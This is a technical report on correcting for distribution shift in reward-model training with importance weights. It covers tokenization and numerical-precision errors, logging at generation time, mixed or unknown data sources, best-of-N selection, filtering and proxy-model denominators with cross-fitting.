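Suppose the generating model gives the standard split of a text into tokens a probability of 0.020 and the only alternative split 0.001. The text then has a probability of 0.021, so scoring the standard split alone underestimates the text's log-probability by 0.05 nats. This error cancels from the likelihood ratio if the current model divides its probability between the splits in the same proportion, but some error remains if training has changed that proportion.

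A developer who saved the sampled tokens can avoid the problem by scoring that exact sequence under both models. The importance-weighting identity then holds for token sequences and gives the right average loss for texts as well. Using the full sum in both the numerator and the denominator is also correct and gives less variable weights, because the ratio for a text is the average of the ratios for its splits, weighted by how often the generating model would have sampled each. But the full sum is rarely practical, since even a text of 50 characters has 49 places where a split might fall, and so up to 2⁴⁹ possible token sequences.

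Saved tokens are less useful if the two models have different tokenizers, because the developer then has to compare the probabilities of texts instead of token sequences. For example, Huang and colleagues found that the longest human-written summary in their data has 48 tokens with GPT-2's tokenizer and 53 with Pythia's. The practical approximation is to score the text under each model using the split that model's tokenizer normally produces.

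### Rounding, batches and experts

Even when all these settings are correct, rounding can make the computed log-probability differ from the one at sampling. Reinforcement learning systems usually generate responses with one program, built for speed, and compute gradients with another. Both implement the same mathematics, but they do the arithmetic in different orders, so they can round differently and compute different probabilities for the same token.

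*Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu et al., 2025) attributes most of the disagreement to BF16, the 16-bit number format now standard in training. BF16 covers a much wider range of sizes than the older FP16 format but stores fewer digits. The next number after 1 is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. Near 20, BF16 numbers are 0.125 apart, compared with about 0.016 for FP16. The paper found that using FP16 in both the training and inference programs brought their token probabilities much closer together.

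*Relax* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning software, reports that Qwen3-4B's log-probabilities from generation and training differed by 0.0122 in BF16 and by 0.0016 in FP16. The nearly eightfold reduction is about what FP16's three extra bits of precision should give. Using FP16 helps only if the sampler also runs in FP16. Scoring old BF16 responses in FP16 computes the model's log-probabilities more accurately, but the sampler drew those responses from a slightly different distribution.

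Batching can change the result even within one program, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains. The result of floating-point addition depends on the order of the terms. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many users' requests together, and its routines order their sums differently for different batch sizes, so a token's probability depends slightly on how busy the server is.

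The company demonstrated this by sampling 1,000 answers to one prompt from a large Qwen model at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most likely token. It got 80 different answers, though all 1,000 should have been identical. They matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave the physicist Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". In exact arithmetic, at most one of the 80 answers has a probability above zero, so data sampled at temperature 0 has no usable exact ratio.

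Routines whose results don't depend on batch size made all 1,000 answers identical. In a separate speed test, they increased the time to generate 1,000 short responses from 26 seconds to 42. Ordinary software can also split its sums differently when scoring a finished response in one pass than when generating it token by token, so rescoring a response in the same program may not reproduce its original log-probability. Scoring code must also switch off dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. Huang and colleagues warn that log-probabilities aren't reproducible with it on.

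In mixture-of-experts models, a small rounding difference can cause a larger difference in a token's probability. A router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If two experts are nearly tied, a change in the last digit can send the token to a different one, and the model then computes the token's probability with different parameters. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes saving the sampler's choice of experts and making the training program use the same ones. The report calls this crucial for stable reinforcement learning and says that DeepSeek has done it since a model from March 2025. A developer can likewise use saved routes to recompute a denominator. For the numerator, the current model should choose its own experts, as it will when it writes responses.

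The evidence on how much numerical mismatch harms training is mixed. In Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiment, the reward collapsed partway through training unless the developers corrected or removed the mismatch. In the *Relax* experiment, BF16 delayed early progress from about step 15 to step 30, but the final reward was nearly the same. Both experiments measure harm to a language model whose errors can affect its next batch of data. Refitting a reward model on a fixed dataset has no such feedback during the fit, so we can't infer from these results how much accuracy the reward model would lose.

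### How per-token errors add up

The log-ratio error of a pair is the sum of its token errors, and it grows faster with length when those errors share a sign. A steady error of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 3 nats over 300 tokens, which multiplies the weight by about 20. Errors of the same typical size mostly cancel if they are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Their sum grows with the square root of the length, so over 300 tokens it is typically 0.01 × √300, or about 0.17 nats, which changes the weight by less than 20%.

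The figures from *Relax* don't include the signs of the errors, so they fit either pattern. The table treats these figures as per-token averages and assumes that the errors are normally distributed in the independent case.

| Error per token | Total over 300 tokens if steady | Total over 300 tokens if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0122 nats (BF16) | 3.7 nats, a factor of 39 | about 0.26 nats, a factor of 1.3 |
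| 0.0016 nats (FP16) | 0.5 nats, a factor of 1.6 | about 0.03 nats, a factor of 1.04 |

Most rounding errors are probably closer to the independent case, but they have a small steady part. A sampler picks a token slightly more often when rounding has raised that token's probability. A recomputed log-probability is therefore lower, on average, than the one at sampling, and the average gap is the KL divergence between the two programs' distributions. Thinking Machines Lab measured a divergence of about 0.001 in the run that corrected for the mismatch. If that is a per-token figure, it implies a steady error of 0.3 nats over 300 tokens and a random error of about 0.8 nats. Temperature and truncation mistakes have larger steady parts, which will dominate in long responses. If the steady error per token is a tenth as large as the random one, their totals are equal after 100 tokens.

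A constant error per token biases the reward model when pairs differ in length. If every pair had 300 tokens, an error of 0.01 nats per token would multiply every weight by e³, or about 20, and the best reward model parameters would stay the same. But if lengths vary, the same error multiplies the weight of a 400-token pair by e², or about 7.4, relative to a 200-token pair. The reward model then fits the long responses at the expense of the short ones.

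*Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), part of the documentation for the reinforcement learning library verl, describes a related problem with real ratios. An average ratio of 1.1 per token gives a weight of 2.6 after 10 tokens and 13,780 after 100, so a rule that discards weights above a fixed limit mostly discards long responses. Li's alternative is to check the geometric mean of the token ratios, with typical bounds of 0.999 and 1.001. A 300-token response at the upper bound would still have a total log ratio of 0.3 nats.

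### What to store at generation time

The most useful record is the log-probability of each sampled token, taken from the sampler after temperature and truncation. The sum of these values is the log of the correct denominator, including the effects of rounding, batching and routing during sampling. Some software logs the values from before temperature and truncation are applied, so developers need to check which values they have. The other items make it possible to compute a matching numerator, or to rebuild the denominator if something went wrong.

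| Save | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Token numbers of the full prompt and the response | Fixes the template, system prompt, spaces and split into tokens |
| Whether the response ended or hit the length limit | Shows whether an end-of-text probability belongs in the sum |
| Exact model checkpoint and tokenizer | Identifies the generating model, including when several versions wrote the data |
| Temperature, truncation rules and their order | Allows the developer to rebuild the sampling distribution |
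| Software version and number format | Helps to explain small differences on rescoring |
| Masks and expert choices, if any | Allows close recomputation for truncated and mixture-of-experts models |

Stored log-probabilities also make mistakes easy to find. The developer can rescore a few hundred responses with the generating model and average the per-token difference from the stored values. The temperature mistake in the two-token example would give an average difference of 0.012 nats, twelve times the edge of Li's band. This test checks only the sampling step. If someone later filtered the responses or chose which ones to pair, that also changed the probability of a comparison appearing in the data, and token log-probabilities don't include that change.

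The basic record, each token's ID and log-probability, is small. At 53 tokens per response and four bytes for each value, the responses in Ackermann and colleagues' 278,496 summary pairs would take up less than a quarter of a gigabyte.

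## Comparisons from people, unknown models and mixed sources

Developers can store log-probabilities only for responses that their own systems generate. Much preference data comes from human writers, commercial models or a mixture of sources, and the information missing from the weight's denominator is different in each case.

### Human writing

If thousands of people answered the same question, some answers would appear more often than others. Human writing therefore has a distribution, h(y | x), and an importance weight exists in principle. But no program computes h, and it can't be estimated by counting answers, because long texts almost never repeat and many datasets have only one human answer per prompt. In Stiennon and colleagues' data, for example, each Reddit post has one summary by its own author.

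When a pair sets that summary (y₂) against one from a known model (y₁), the log of the weight is

log w = [log π(y₁ | x) − log μ(y₁ | x)] + [log π(y₂ | x) − log h(y₂ | x)]

The developer can compute three of these four terms. A language model fitted to human text, or a classifier, can help estimate the fourth, and all of the error in the log-ratio then comes from the human half of the pair.

### What commercial providers return

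OpenAI's API can return the log-probability of each token a model generates, plus those of up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* says that support for such options varies, especially for newer reasoning models, which write hidden text before they answer. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message saying that log-probabilities are unavailable for reasoning models and associates it with the GPT-5 series.

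Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. The layer ignores requests for log-probabilities, according to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* and a 2026 Chinese edition of the page, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*. These pages don't cover Anthropic's own interface.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, surveyed OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to more than 60 providers. Of the 710 endpoints (each one model at one provider) that answered, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities. Fireworks and Azure returned 5 log-probabilities per token, xAI returned 8 and the others returned 20.

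OpenAI's option returns log-probabilities only for tokens that the model has just generated, so a developer must request them when collecting the data. Some endpoints may let a developer supply the start of an old answer and ask for the next token's probabilities. That would take one request per token, and the token in the data might not be among the alternatives returned. In that case, the developer knows only that its log-probability is no higher than the lowest one returned.

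The returned alternative tokens are useful for correcting the temperature. Suppose the 20 returned tokens have a total probability of 0.99 at temperature 1, the most likely has 0.6 and the least likely has 0.0005. At temperature 0.7, leaving out the rest of the vocabulary changes the log-probability by less than 0.001 nats.

Hidden reasoning is a harder problem. If c is the hidden text, the probability of the visible answer is

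μ(y | x) = Σ μ(c | x) · μ(y | x, c), over every possible c

Even if a provider returned log-probabilities for the visible tokens, they would give only μ(y | x, c), the probability of the answer given the one piece of reasoning that the model happened to write. A model may be almost certain to answer "42" once its reasoning has arrived at 42, although only 30% of its attempts arrive there. Using 1 instead of 0.3 in the denominator makes the weight about 3.3 times too small.

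### Named models in altered form

A developer can score old responses with a downloaded copy of an open model, but the company that served the model may have altered it, such as by quantizing it (storing its parameters with fewer bits), watermarking its text or fine-tuning it further. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, checked 31 endpoints at nine companies that served Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They sampled responses from each endpoint and from Meta's published weights, then measured how often two responses agreed character by character, both within each set and between the sets. Eleven of the 31 endpoints differed from the published weights. By this measure, Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

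Passing the test is weaker evidence. In simulations averaging ten samples per prompt, the test detected altered models with a median power of 77.4%, but was much worse at detecting a switch to 16-bit numbers. A difference too small to detect could still add up to several nats over a long response.

A rank-based test by Zhu and colleagues may be more practical for existing data, since many datasets have only one response per prompt from each model. As *DiFR* (2025) describes it, the test needs only one response per prompt from the service, which it compares with about 100 from a local copy of the model.

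A served model can also change while someone is collecting data. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models. They found none at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. No provider confirmed a specific change, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Still, the rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, so a year of data collected under one model name may come from two distributions.

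### Public datasets

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) presents a dataset of 63,967 instructions, each with four responses scored by GPT-4. The responses to each instruction come from four different models, drawn from a pool of 17. GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo and Google's Bard are commercial, and the other 14 are open models. If every model was equally likely to be drawn, about a third of the response pairs include at least one response from a commercial model. OpenAI has announced that it will shut down gpt-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo on October 23, 2026, after which outside developers won't be able to sample from them.

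Cui and colleagues added a random principle, such as an instruction to be truthful, to the system prompt for each response from the open models. The developer must know that principle to compute the denominator, or else average the response's probability over all the principles that Cui and colleagues might have used.

Anthropic's helpful and harmless data has fewer sources. Cui and colleagues count 118,263 human comparisons in the helpfulness part, with responses that average 95 tokens. The responses came from Anthropic's own unreleased models, so outside developers have to estimate the denominator of every likelihood ratio.

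Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) train reward models on 155,577 of these comparisons. Learning a model's name afterwards helps in computing exact likelihoods only if its weights are public and the site used an unaltered version.

In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the source of preference data may be unknown or a mix of models. If no suitable model is available, they fit one to the responses.

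### Two valid denominators

Suppose that several known models wrote the data and the developer can score text with all of them. Let αₖ be the share of responses from model k, with distribution μₖ. For a single response y, the developer can divide by the probability under the model that wrote it or by the average over all the models:

- Per-source weight: π(y | x) / μₖ(y | x), where model k wrote y
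- Mixture weight: π(y | x) / m(y | x), where m(y | x) = Σ αₖ μₖ(y | x)

Per-source weights and mixture weights both give the right average. The importance-weighting identity holds for each model's responses separately when they have per-source weights, and so for all of them together. The pooled data has distribution m, so the identity also holds for mixture weights, with m in place of μ.

The mixture weight varies less. Suppose responses are either paragraphs or lists, the models differ only in how often they use each style, and two models each wrote half the data.

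| | Paragraph | List |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the current model | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Probability under model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Probability under model 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Per-source weight if model 1 wrote it | 0.67 | 4 |
| Per-source weight if model 2 wrote it | 6 | 0.44 |
| Mixture weight | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The average squared weight is 2.89 with per-source weights and 1.04 with mixture weights. A thousand responses therefore have an effective sample size of about 346 in the first case and 962 in the second.

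The difference arises because the per-source weight of a paragraph is either 0.67 or 6, depending on which model wrote it. The reward model receives only the text, so this variation only adds noise. Model 1 wrote 90% of the paragraphs, so their average weight is 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.2, which is the mixture weight. Averaging over the source in this way never increases the average squared weight, whatever the models are.

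Mixture denominators take more computation than per-source ones. For 100,000 pairs from two models, per-source denominators take 200,000 forward passes, one for each response, or none if the developer stored the log-probabilities at generation. Mixture denominators take 400,000, because both models must score every response. Either kind needs to be computed only once. UltraFeedback's 255,864 responses would take 4.3 million passes with all 17 models, but three are commercial models that the developer can't run. A developer could drop every pair that includes a response from those three and use a mixture of the other 14. This is valid because Cui and colleagues chose the models at random, before seeing any responses.

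Mixture weights are most useful when the sources are very different. Suppose model 1 wrote 90% of the data and uses lists once in a million responses, while model 2 wrote 10% and uses paragraphs just as rarely. The current model uses each style half the time. Nearly every response has a per-source weight of 0.5, so paragraphs keep 90% of the influence when they should have 50%. In theory, lists by model 1 would correct this because each has a weight of 500,000, but an ordinary dataset won't contain any. The mixture weights are 0.56 for paragraphs and 5 for lists, which gives the styles equal influence. Long responses resemble this case because small differences at each token accumulate, making most responses much more likely under the model that wrote them.

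### Pairs from two different models

The mixture for single responses doesn't carry over directly to pairs. If one model wrote the first response and the other wrote the second, in random order, the pair's probability is

q(y₁, y₂) = ½ [μ₁(y₁) μ₂(y₂) + μ₂(y₁) μ₁(y₂)]

(The prompt is omitted to keep the formula short.) The product m(y₁) · m(y₂) would also include pairs in which the same model wrote both responses, and this dataset has none. With the paragraph and list models from the first example, the error is large:

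| Pair | True probability q | Product of mixtures | Probability under π | Correct weight | Weight from the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two paragraphs | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 4.00 | 1.44 |
| One of each | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Two lists | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 1.78 | 0.64 |

The wrong weights barely correct for the shift. The current model often writes two paragraphs, which are rare in the data, but the product gives those pairs only about a third of the weight they need. The wrong weights average 0.97, so checking that the average is close to 1 wouldn't reveal the problem.

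For K models, with every pair of different models equally likely, the correct denominator is

q(y₁, y₂) = [K² m(y₁) m(y₂) − Σ μₖ(y₁) μₖ(y₂)] / [K(K − 1)]

The subtraction removes the pairs in which one model would have written both responses. Computing it requires no forward passes beyond those for m. On a site like Arena, where some models are paired more often than others, the developer would instead average μⱼ(y₁) μₖ(y₂) over the model pairs, weighting each pair by how often it occurred. The per-source denominator, μⱼ(y₁) · μₖ(y₂) for the two models that actually wrote the responses, is also valid but has the higher variance described above.

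### Choosing the best of several responses

Selecting responses changes the denominator even when the model is known. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes N candidates and a judge picks the best. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derive the distribution of the winner, assuming that no two different responses have the same reward:

P(y wins | x) = F(x, y)^N − F⁻(x, y)^N

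F(x, y) is the probability that a fresh candidate has a reward no higher than that of y, and F⁻(x, y) is the probability that its reward is strictly lower. The probability that all N candidates are no better than y is F^N. Subtracting the probability that all N are worse, (F⁻)^N, leaves the probability that y wins.

Any one long response has a tiny probability, so the formula is close to N · F^(N−1) · μ(y | x). With 16 candidates, a response near the top of the range is 16 times as likely to appear in the data as it is under μ, and a median response is about 2,000 times less likely. Dividing by μ alone therefore makes the top response's weight 16 times too large and the median response's weight about 2,000 times too small.

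The rejected response usually comes from the same set of candidates, so the probability of the pair isn't a product of two separate terms. If the judge pairs the best candidate with the worst, the other N − 2 must fall between them. For long responses, the probability of the pair is then approximately

N(N − 1) · μ(y₊) · μ(y₋) · [F(y₊) − F(y₋)]^(N−2)

If two responses are drawn independently from μ, the probability of getting the pair y₊ and y₋ is 2 · μ(y₊) · μ(y₋). Keeping only the best and worst of four candidates changes this probability. A pair becomes 4.9 times as common if its responses are 90 percentile points apart, but only 6% as common if they are 10 points apart. The data then contains few of the close comparisons that a reward model needs to rank similar responses.

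When a fallible judge's choice both selects the pair and labels it, the label probabilities also differ from those for a randomly drawn pair, so they no longer cancel out of the weight. A developer who saved all N candidates can avoid both problems by drawing two at random and having someone make a new comparison.

### Filtering and deduplication

If a filter keeps a pair with probability s(y₁, y₂), the correct weight is the original weight divided by s, up to a constant. UltraFeedback's four responses per instruction make 383,802 possible pairs, but Cui and colleagues count 340,025, presumably because equal scores give no preference. Responses of similar quality are more likely to tie, so the similar-quality pairs that remain need extra weight.

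For a fixed rule, such as dropping every pair that contains a refusal, s is either 1 or 0. The surviving pairs keep their correct relative weights, but the data no longer covers refusals, which the current model may still write. The weights need correcting if the developer keeps sampling until every prompt has an acceptable pair. If 10% of pairs pass for one prompt and all pass for another, each surviving pair for the first prompt is ten times as likely to appear as μ implies, so its weight must be divided by ten.

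Exact deduplication mainly affects short answers, because long ones almost never repeat exactly. If a model gives an answer with probability 0.3, ten samples contain three copies on average, but deduplication leaves at most one. Storing the number of copies and multiplying the weight by it corrects for the removed copies. Removing near-duplicates can also affect long answers, and the size of each group of similar texts then gives only an approximate correction. Dropping pairs of identical responses doesn't affect the fitted reward model, because their loss is 0.69 for any parameters.

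### Learning weights without a ratio

Driss and colleagues choose weights without using information about who wrote the responses. They start with a small, carefully labeled target dataset and look for weights on the larger training data that minimize the reward model's loss on the target. All the weights start at 1. After some training, the method computes how a small change in each weight would have altered the final target loss, a derivative called a metagradient. It then adjusts each weight in the direction that would reduce the loss. To handle new data, the method can learn a formula that computes a comparison's weight from a numerical representation of its text.

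They tested this on the Arena comparisons with a reward model with half a billion parameters, using 6,796 comparisons on science, mathematics and coding as the target. The loss on a separate test set was 0.578, about 15% lower than with equal weights. The best method that selected a subset of the data reached 0.619.

Learned weights can also compensate for bad labels. An importance weight depends only on the responses, so a careless vote counts as much as a careful one on the same pair. But learning the weights requires a labeled target dataset. To correct for a changing language model, that dataset would have to contain labeled comparisons of the model's latest responses, which importance weighting doesn't need. Driss and colleagues' target datasets cover specialized subjects, so their results don't show how many new labels that correction would take.

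## Estimating the denominator with a proxy language model

A developer who can't score old responses under the model that generated them can still compute the numerator of the importance weight with the current model, so only the denominator is missing. Leaving it out takes the least work, using a public model that resembles the source takes more, and fine-tuning a model on the responses takes the most.

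### Leaving the denominator out

*WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced weighted preference optimization, which uses no denominator. The paper applies the method to about 63,000 UltraFeedback pairs written by other models and justifies omitting the denominator with a thought experiment. If the current model generated new pairs forever and only those in the labeled dataset were kept, each pair would appear in proportion to π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x), so the method uses that product as the pair's weight.

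The argument would work if the table held every possible pair once. A real table holds a tiny fraction of them, and which ones it holds depends on the generating model. Suppose a prompt has a million possible formal answers and a million casual ones, all equally likely within their style. The generating model writes formally 90% of the time and the current model 50% of the time. A thousand old responses then include about 900 formal ones and 100 casual ones. Each has the same probability under the current model, one in two million, so each gets the same weight, and formal answers keep 90% of the influence. Dividing by the generating model's probabilities would give formal answers a weight of 0.56 and casual ones a weight of 5, so the two styles would have equal influence.

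Ackermann and colleagues object that omitting the denominator is correct only for a uniform source, but they accept that uniformity may be a reasonable assumption for a developer who has no access to the source. However, any real source is more likely to produce some kinds of answer than others, and the denominator has to remove that bias.

The version that Zhou and colleagues recommend normalizes for length and divides each token's probability by the average probability of a token sampled from the current model. If two tokens have probabilities 0.70 and 0.30, that average is 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.58, so the more likely token contributes a factor of 1.21 and the other 0.52. This stops prompts on which the model is confident from getting higher weights than the rest. However, the divisor also comes from the current model, so a response gets the same weight whoever wrote it. The weight measures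 how typical the response is of the current model and does not account for how common it was in the data.

Such a weight can still be useful. On AlpacaEval 2, an automated comparison with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, it raised the length-adjusted win rate from 20.6% to 24.4% for a Mistral model and from 28.2% to 33.8% for a Llama 3 model, averaged over five runs. Scores on a second benchmark, MT-bench, barely changed. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the win rate rose for three of four models on summaries and fell for both models on the chatbot task, although they write that the method consistently improved on direct preference optimization. All of these experiments train the language model directly on the comparisons, so they don't measure how the weights would affect a separate reward model.

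### Borrowing a public model

A borrowed model, with distribution μ̂, takes the place of μ in the denominator. For a single response, the log-ratio error is then

log ŵ − log w = log μ(y | x) − log μ̂(y | x)

Averaging this over responses from the generating model gives

Σ μ(y | x) · log [μ(y | x) / μ̂(y | x)]

which is the KL divergence from the source to the proxy. It can't be negative, so on the source's own responses a proxy makes the log weight too large on average. For a pair of independent responses, the average error is twice as large.

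Suppose a perfect proxy would give the old responses an average log-probability of −1.50 nats per token, and the borrowed model gives them −1.52. The divergence is 0.02 nats per token. A pair of 100-token responses has 200 tokens, so the average error is 4 nats, which makes a typical weight about 55 times too large.

That factor is harmful only because it varies between pairs. When token errors are small, independent and roughly normal, their variance is about twice the divergence, or 0.04 per token. Over 200 tokens, the standard deviation of the total error is √8, or 2.8 nats. Even with a proxy whose loss is only about 1.3% higher than the best possible, a pair whose error is one standard deviation above average therefore gets 17 times the weight it should, relative to a pair with average error.

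The developer sees the −1.52 but doesn't know that −1.50 was achievable, because that figure depends on how unpredictable the source was. The developer therefore can't calculate a proxy's divergence from the source using the data, but can still rank candidate proxies, because the unknown term is the same for all of them. If one public model gives the old responses an average log-probability of −140 nats and another gives them −131, the second model's divergence from the source is 9 nats per response lower. The comparison should use totals for whole responses instead of per-token averages, since the two models may split text into tokens differently.

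Mixing several candidate models gives some protection against choosing a bad one. If the denominator is the average of four models' probabilities for a response, it is at least a quarter of the highest of the four. Its log is therefore at most 1.4 nats below the highest model's log-probability, regardless of the response's length. This takes three more scoring passes per response than using one model.

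If the developer uses the current model's starting checkpoint as the proxy, since it is already available, the ratios correct only for how far the current model has moved from that checkpoint. They don't correct for the original difference between the checkpoint and the source that wrote the data. Before training begins, the current model and the checkpoint are identical, so every weight is 1 regardless of the source.

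### Fine-tuning on the responses

Direct preference optimization requires a reference model, normally the one that generated the responses. Rafailov et al. (2023) introduced the method and advise developers without that model to train a reference model on the preferred responses. This suits direct preference optimization because training starts from the reference model, and a good starting point should imitate good answers. But it gives the wrong denominator for an importance weight, which should be the probability of the response under the model that generated it.

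Suppose the generating model writes two responses independently and a labeler picks one. Let W(y) be the chance that response y would beat a fresh response from the same model. The preferred responses then have the distribution

μ₊(y | x) = 2 · W(y) · μ(y | x)

The factor of 2 appears because either of the two responses could be y. Even a perfect fit to the preferred responses therefore multiplies a pair's denominator by 4 · W(y₁) · W(y₂).

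| Pair | W of each response | Denominator, relative to the correct one | Weight, relative to the correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two good responses | 0.9 and 0.9 | 3.24 | 0.31 |
| One good, one poor | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Two poor responses | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.04 | 25 |

This error raises the weight of pairs of poor responses by a factor of 81 relative to pairs of good ones. Reinforcement learning moves the current model toward responses that people prefer, so the weights should favor pairs of good responses, and the error works against this. Training the proxy on both the chosen and the rejected responses fixes the problem, because the rejected responses have the distribution 2 · [1 − W(y)] · μ(y | x), and averaging that with μ₊ gives back μ.

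Ordinary fine-tuning has the right objective because it minimizes the KL divergence from the data's source to the model, as Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* This divergence is the average log-ratio error derived above. But the average is over the source's responses, so responses that the source rarely wrote count little toward it, even though they have the largest weights. Xiao and colleagues also note that models trained this way tend to overestimate the probability of rare responses. That would make the denominator too large, and the weight too small, for the kinds of response that the current model has started to favor.

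They also argue, without testing it at that point in the paper, that estimating two text densities separately and then dividing hardly works because the errors accumulate, and they recommend a classifier instead. A developer with the current model has to estimate only the density in the denominator. This removes one source of error, but the error in the denominator still accumulates over tokens. Xu and colleagues' doubly robust method adds a second model that can compensate for the proxy's mistakes.

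A single proxy can also handle mixed data. If the developer trains it on responses from every source without source labels, it learns the average of the sources' distributions, which is the denominator of the lower-variance mixture weight. To capture pairing rules, such as never pairing a model with itself, the developer can train the proxy to predict the second response from the prompt and the first response. Multiplying the probability of the first response by the probability of the second given the first then estimates the probability of the whole pair without assuming that the two are independent.

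### How a small error per token can grow

Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, bound the error caused by estimating the denominator. They study how to estimate the average reward of one policy, a rule for choosing a sequence of actions, from records of another policy. The importance weight is the product of the ratios at each step, as it is for text if each token counts as an action.

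Let H be the number of steps, and suppose the estimated probability of each action is always within a fraction δ of the true one. Suppose also that the proxy's training data is independent of the records it reweights. If v is the true value, the average estimate differs from v by at most

max{ (1 / (1 − δ))^H − 1, 1 − (1 / (1 + δ))^H } · v

The proof also applies to a reward model's average loss, because the proof requires only a quantity that is never negative. In this case, H is the number of tokens in the pair. The table gives the largest possible average estimate as a multiple of the true value.

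| Largest error per token | 50 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| 1% | 1.65 | 7.5 |
| 5% | 13 | 28,500 |

Liu and colleagues construct an example in which exponential growth occurs. An agent chooses between 0 and 1 at each of H steps and earns a reward of 1 only if it always chooses 0. The old policy picks each option with probability 0.5, while the new policy always picks 0. The rewarded sequence has probability 2^−H under the old policy and a true weight of 2^H, so the estimate using exact weights averages 1. If the proxy instead gives 0 a probability of 0.5 − δ/2 at every step of that sequence, the estimate averages (1 − δ)^−H, which is 7.5 for a 1% error (δ = 0.01) and 200 steps.

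In this construction, only one sequence has a nonzero weight, so the error is a constant factor and doesn't change the reward model's fit.

The proxy's error becomes harmful when its direction differs between responses. Suppose the current model writes a run of only 0s half the time and a run of only 1s the other half. The proxy's probability for the repeated symbol is 1% too low in runs of 0s and 1% too high in runs of 1s. After 200 steps, the run of 0s gets (1.01 / 0.99)^200, or about 55 times, the weight of the run of 1s, when the two should count equally. A proxy could make this mistake if its probabilities are slightly too low for bulleted text and slightly too high for plain paragraphs, because a response's style affects most of its tokens.

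Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which an agent moved around a flat map for 15 steps, choosing among five actions. They estimated the old policy from similar past situations with a nearest-neighbor method, and varied the amount of data. An average error of 0.06 in the action probabilities made some value estimates wrong by more than 50%. For an action with probability 0.2, an error of 0.06 is a relative error of 30%. A good language model proxy should usually be more accurate than that on common tokens, but it has to be accurate over hundreds of steps instead of 15.

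### Memorized responses and cross-fitting

A proxy gives higher probabilities to the responses it trained on than to new responses from the same source. If it then scores its own training data, the denominators are too large and the weights too small.

Suppose the proxy's loss is 1.47 nats per token on its training responses and 1.50 on new ones. The gap of 0.03 adds up to 6 nats for a pair with 200 tokens and 12 nats for a pair with 400. The longer pair's weight therefore shrinks about 400 times more than the shorter pair's. The gap also varies with content, since a model memorizes some responses more thoroughly than others.

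With enough training, the proxy memorizes the data. For a prompt with two different responses, it gives each a probability of 0.5, so the denominator is 0.25 for every pair. A constant denominator does not affect the fit, so the weight is effectively π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x) again, the same as without a proxy.

Cross-fitting prevents this by making sure that no proxy scores a response it trained on:

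1. Divide the prompts into five groups, keeping all responses to the same prompt together.
2. Fine-tune five copies of one starting model, each on four of the groups.
3. Score each group with the copy that didn't train on it.
4. Divide the weights in each group by their average.

The last step is necessary because the five copies won't be equally good. If one copy's log-probabilities are 0.005 nats per token lower than the others', the weights in its group will be 2.7 times larger for 200-token pairs. The averages are noisy when a few weights dominate, so the groups shouldn't be too small.

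Each copy trains on 80% of the data, so five copies take about four times as much training as a single proxy. The number of scoring passes doesn't change. Cross-fitting also satisfies the independence condition in Liu and colleagues' bound, at least within each group. But it can't undo memorization by the starting model. A public model released after a public preference dataset may already have been trained on it, in which case the developer needs an older starting model or one with documented training data.

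### When estimated weights beat the true ones

An estimated denominator can give a lower variance than the exact one, which this report has so far treated as the ideal. In *Importance Sampling Via the Estimated Sampler*, Henmi, Yoshida and Eguchi (2007) consider samples from a distribution that belongs to a known family with adjustable parameters. They show that fitting the parameters to those samples by maximum likelihood, and dividing by the fitted probabilities, gives a lower variance in large samples than dividing by the true ones.

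An example with two responses, A and B, shows how this is possible. The generating model writes each with probability 0.5, and the current model writes A with probability 0.8. We want to estimate that 0.8 from old responses, as a simple example of estimating an average over the current model's responses. In 100 old responses, A happens to appear 58 times and B 42 times.

The true weight of A is 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6, so the estimate is 0.58 × 1.6 = 0.928. This is too high because A appeared more often than expected, and the true weight doesn't correct for that. A proxy fitted to the same 100 responses gives A a probability of 0.58, so the weight becomes 0.8 / 0.58 and the estimate is exactly 0.58 × 0.8 / 0.58 = 0.8. The chance excess cancels for any counts, as long as both responses appear.

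| Denominator for A | Estimate |
|---|---|
| True probability, 0.5 | 0.928 |
| True probability, with the weights rescaled to average 1 | 0.847 |
| Fitted to the same 100 responses, 0.58 | 0.800 |
| Fitted to 100 other responses, 45 of them A | 1.031 |

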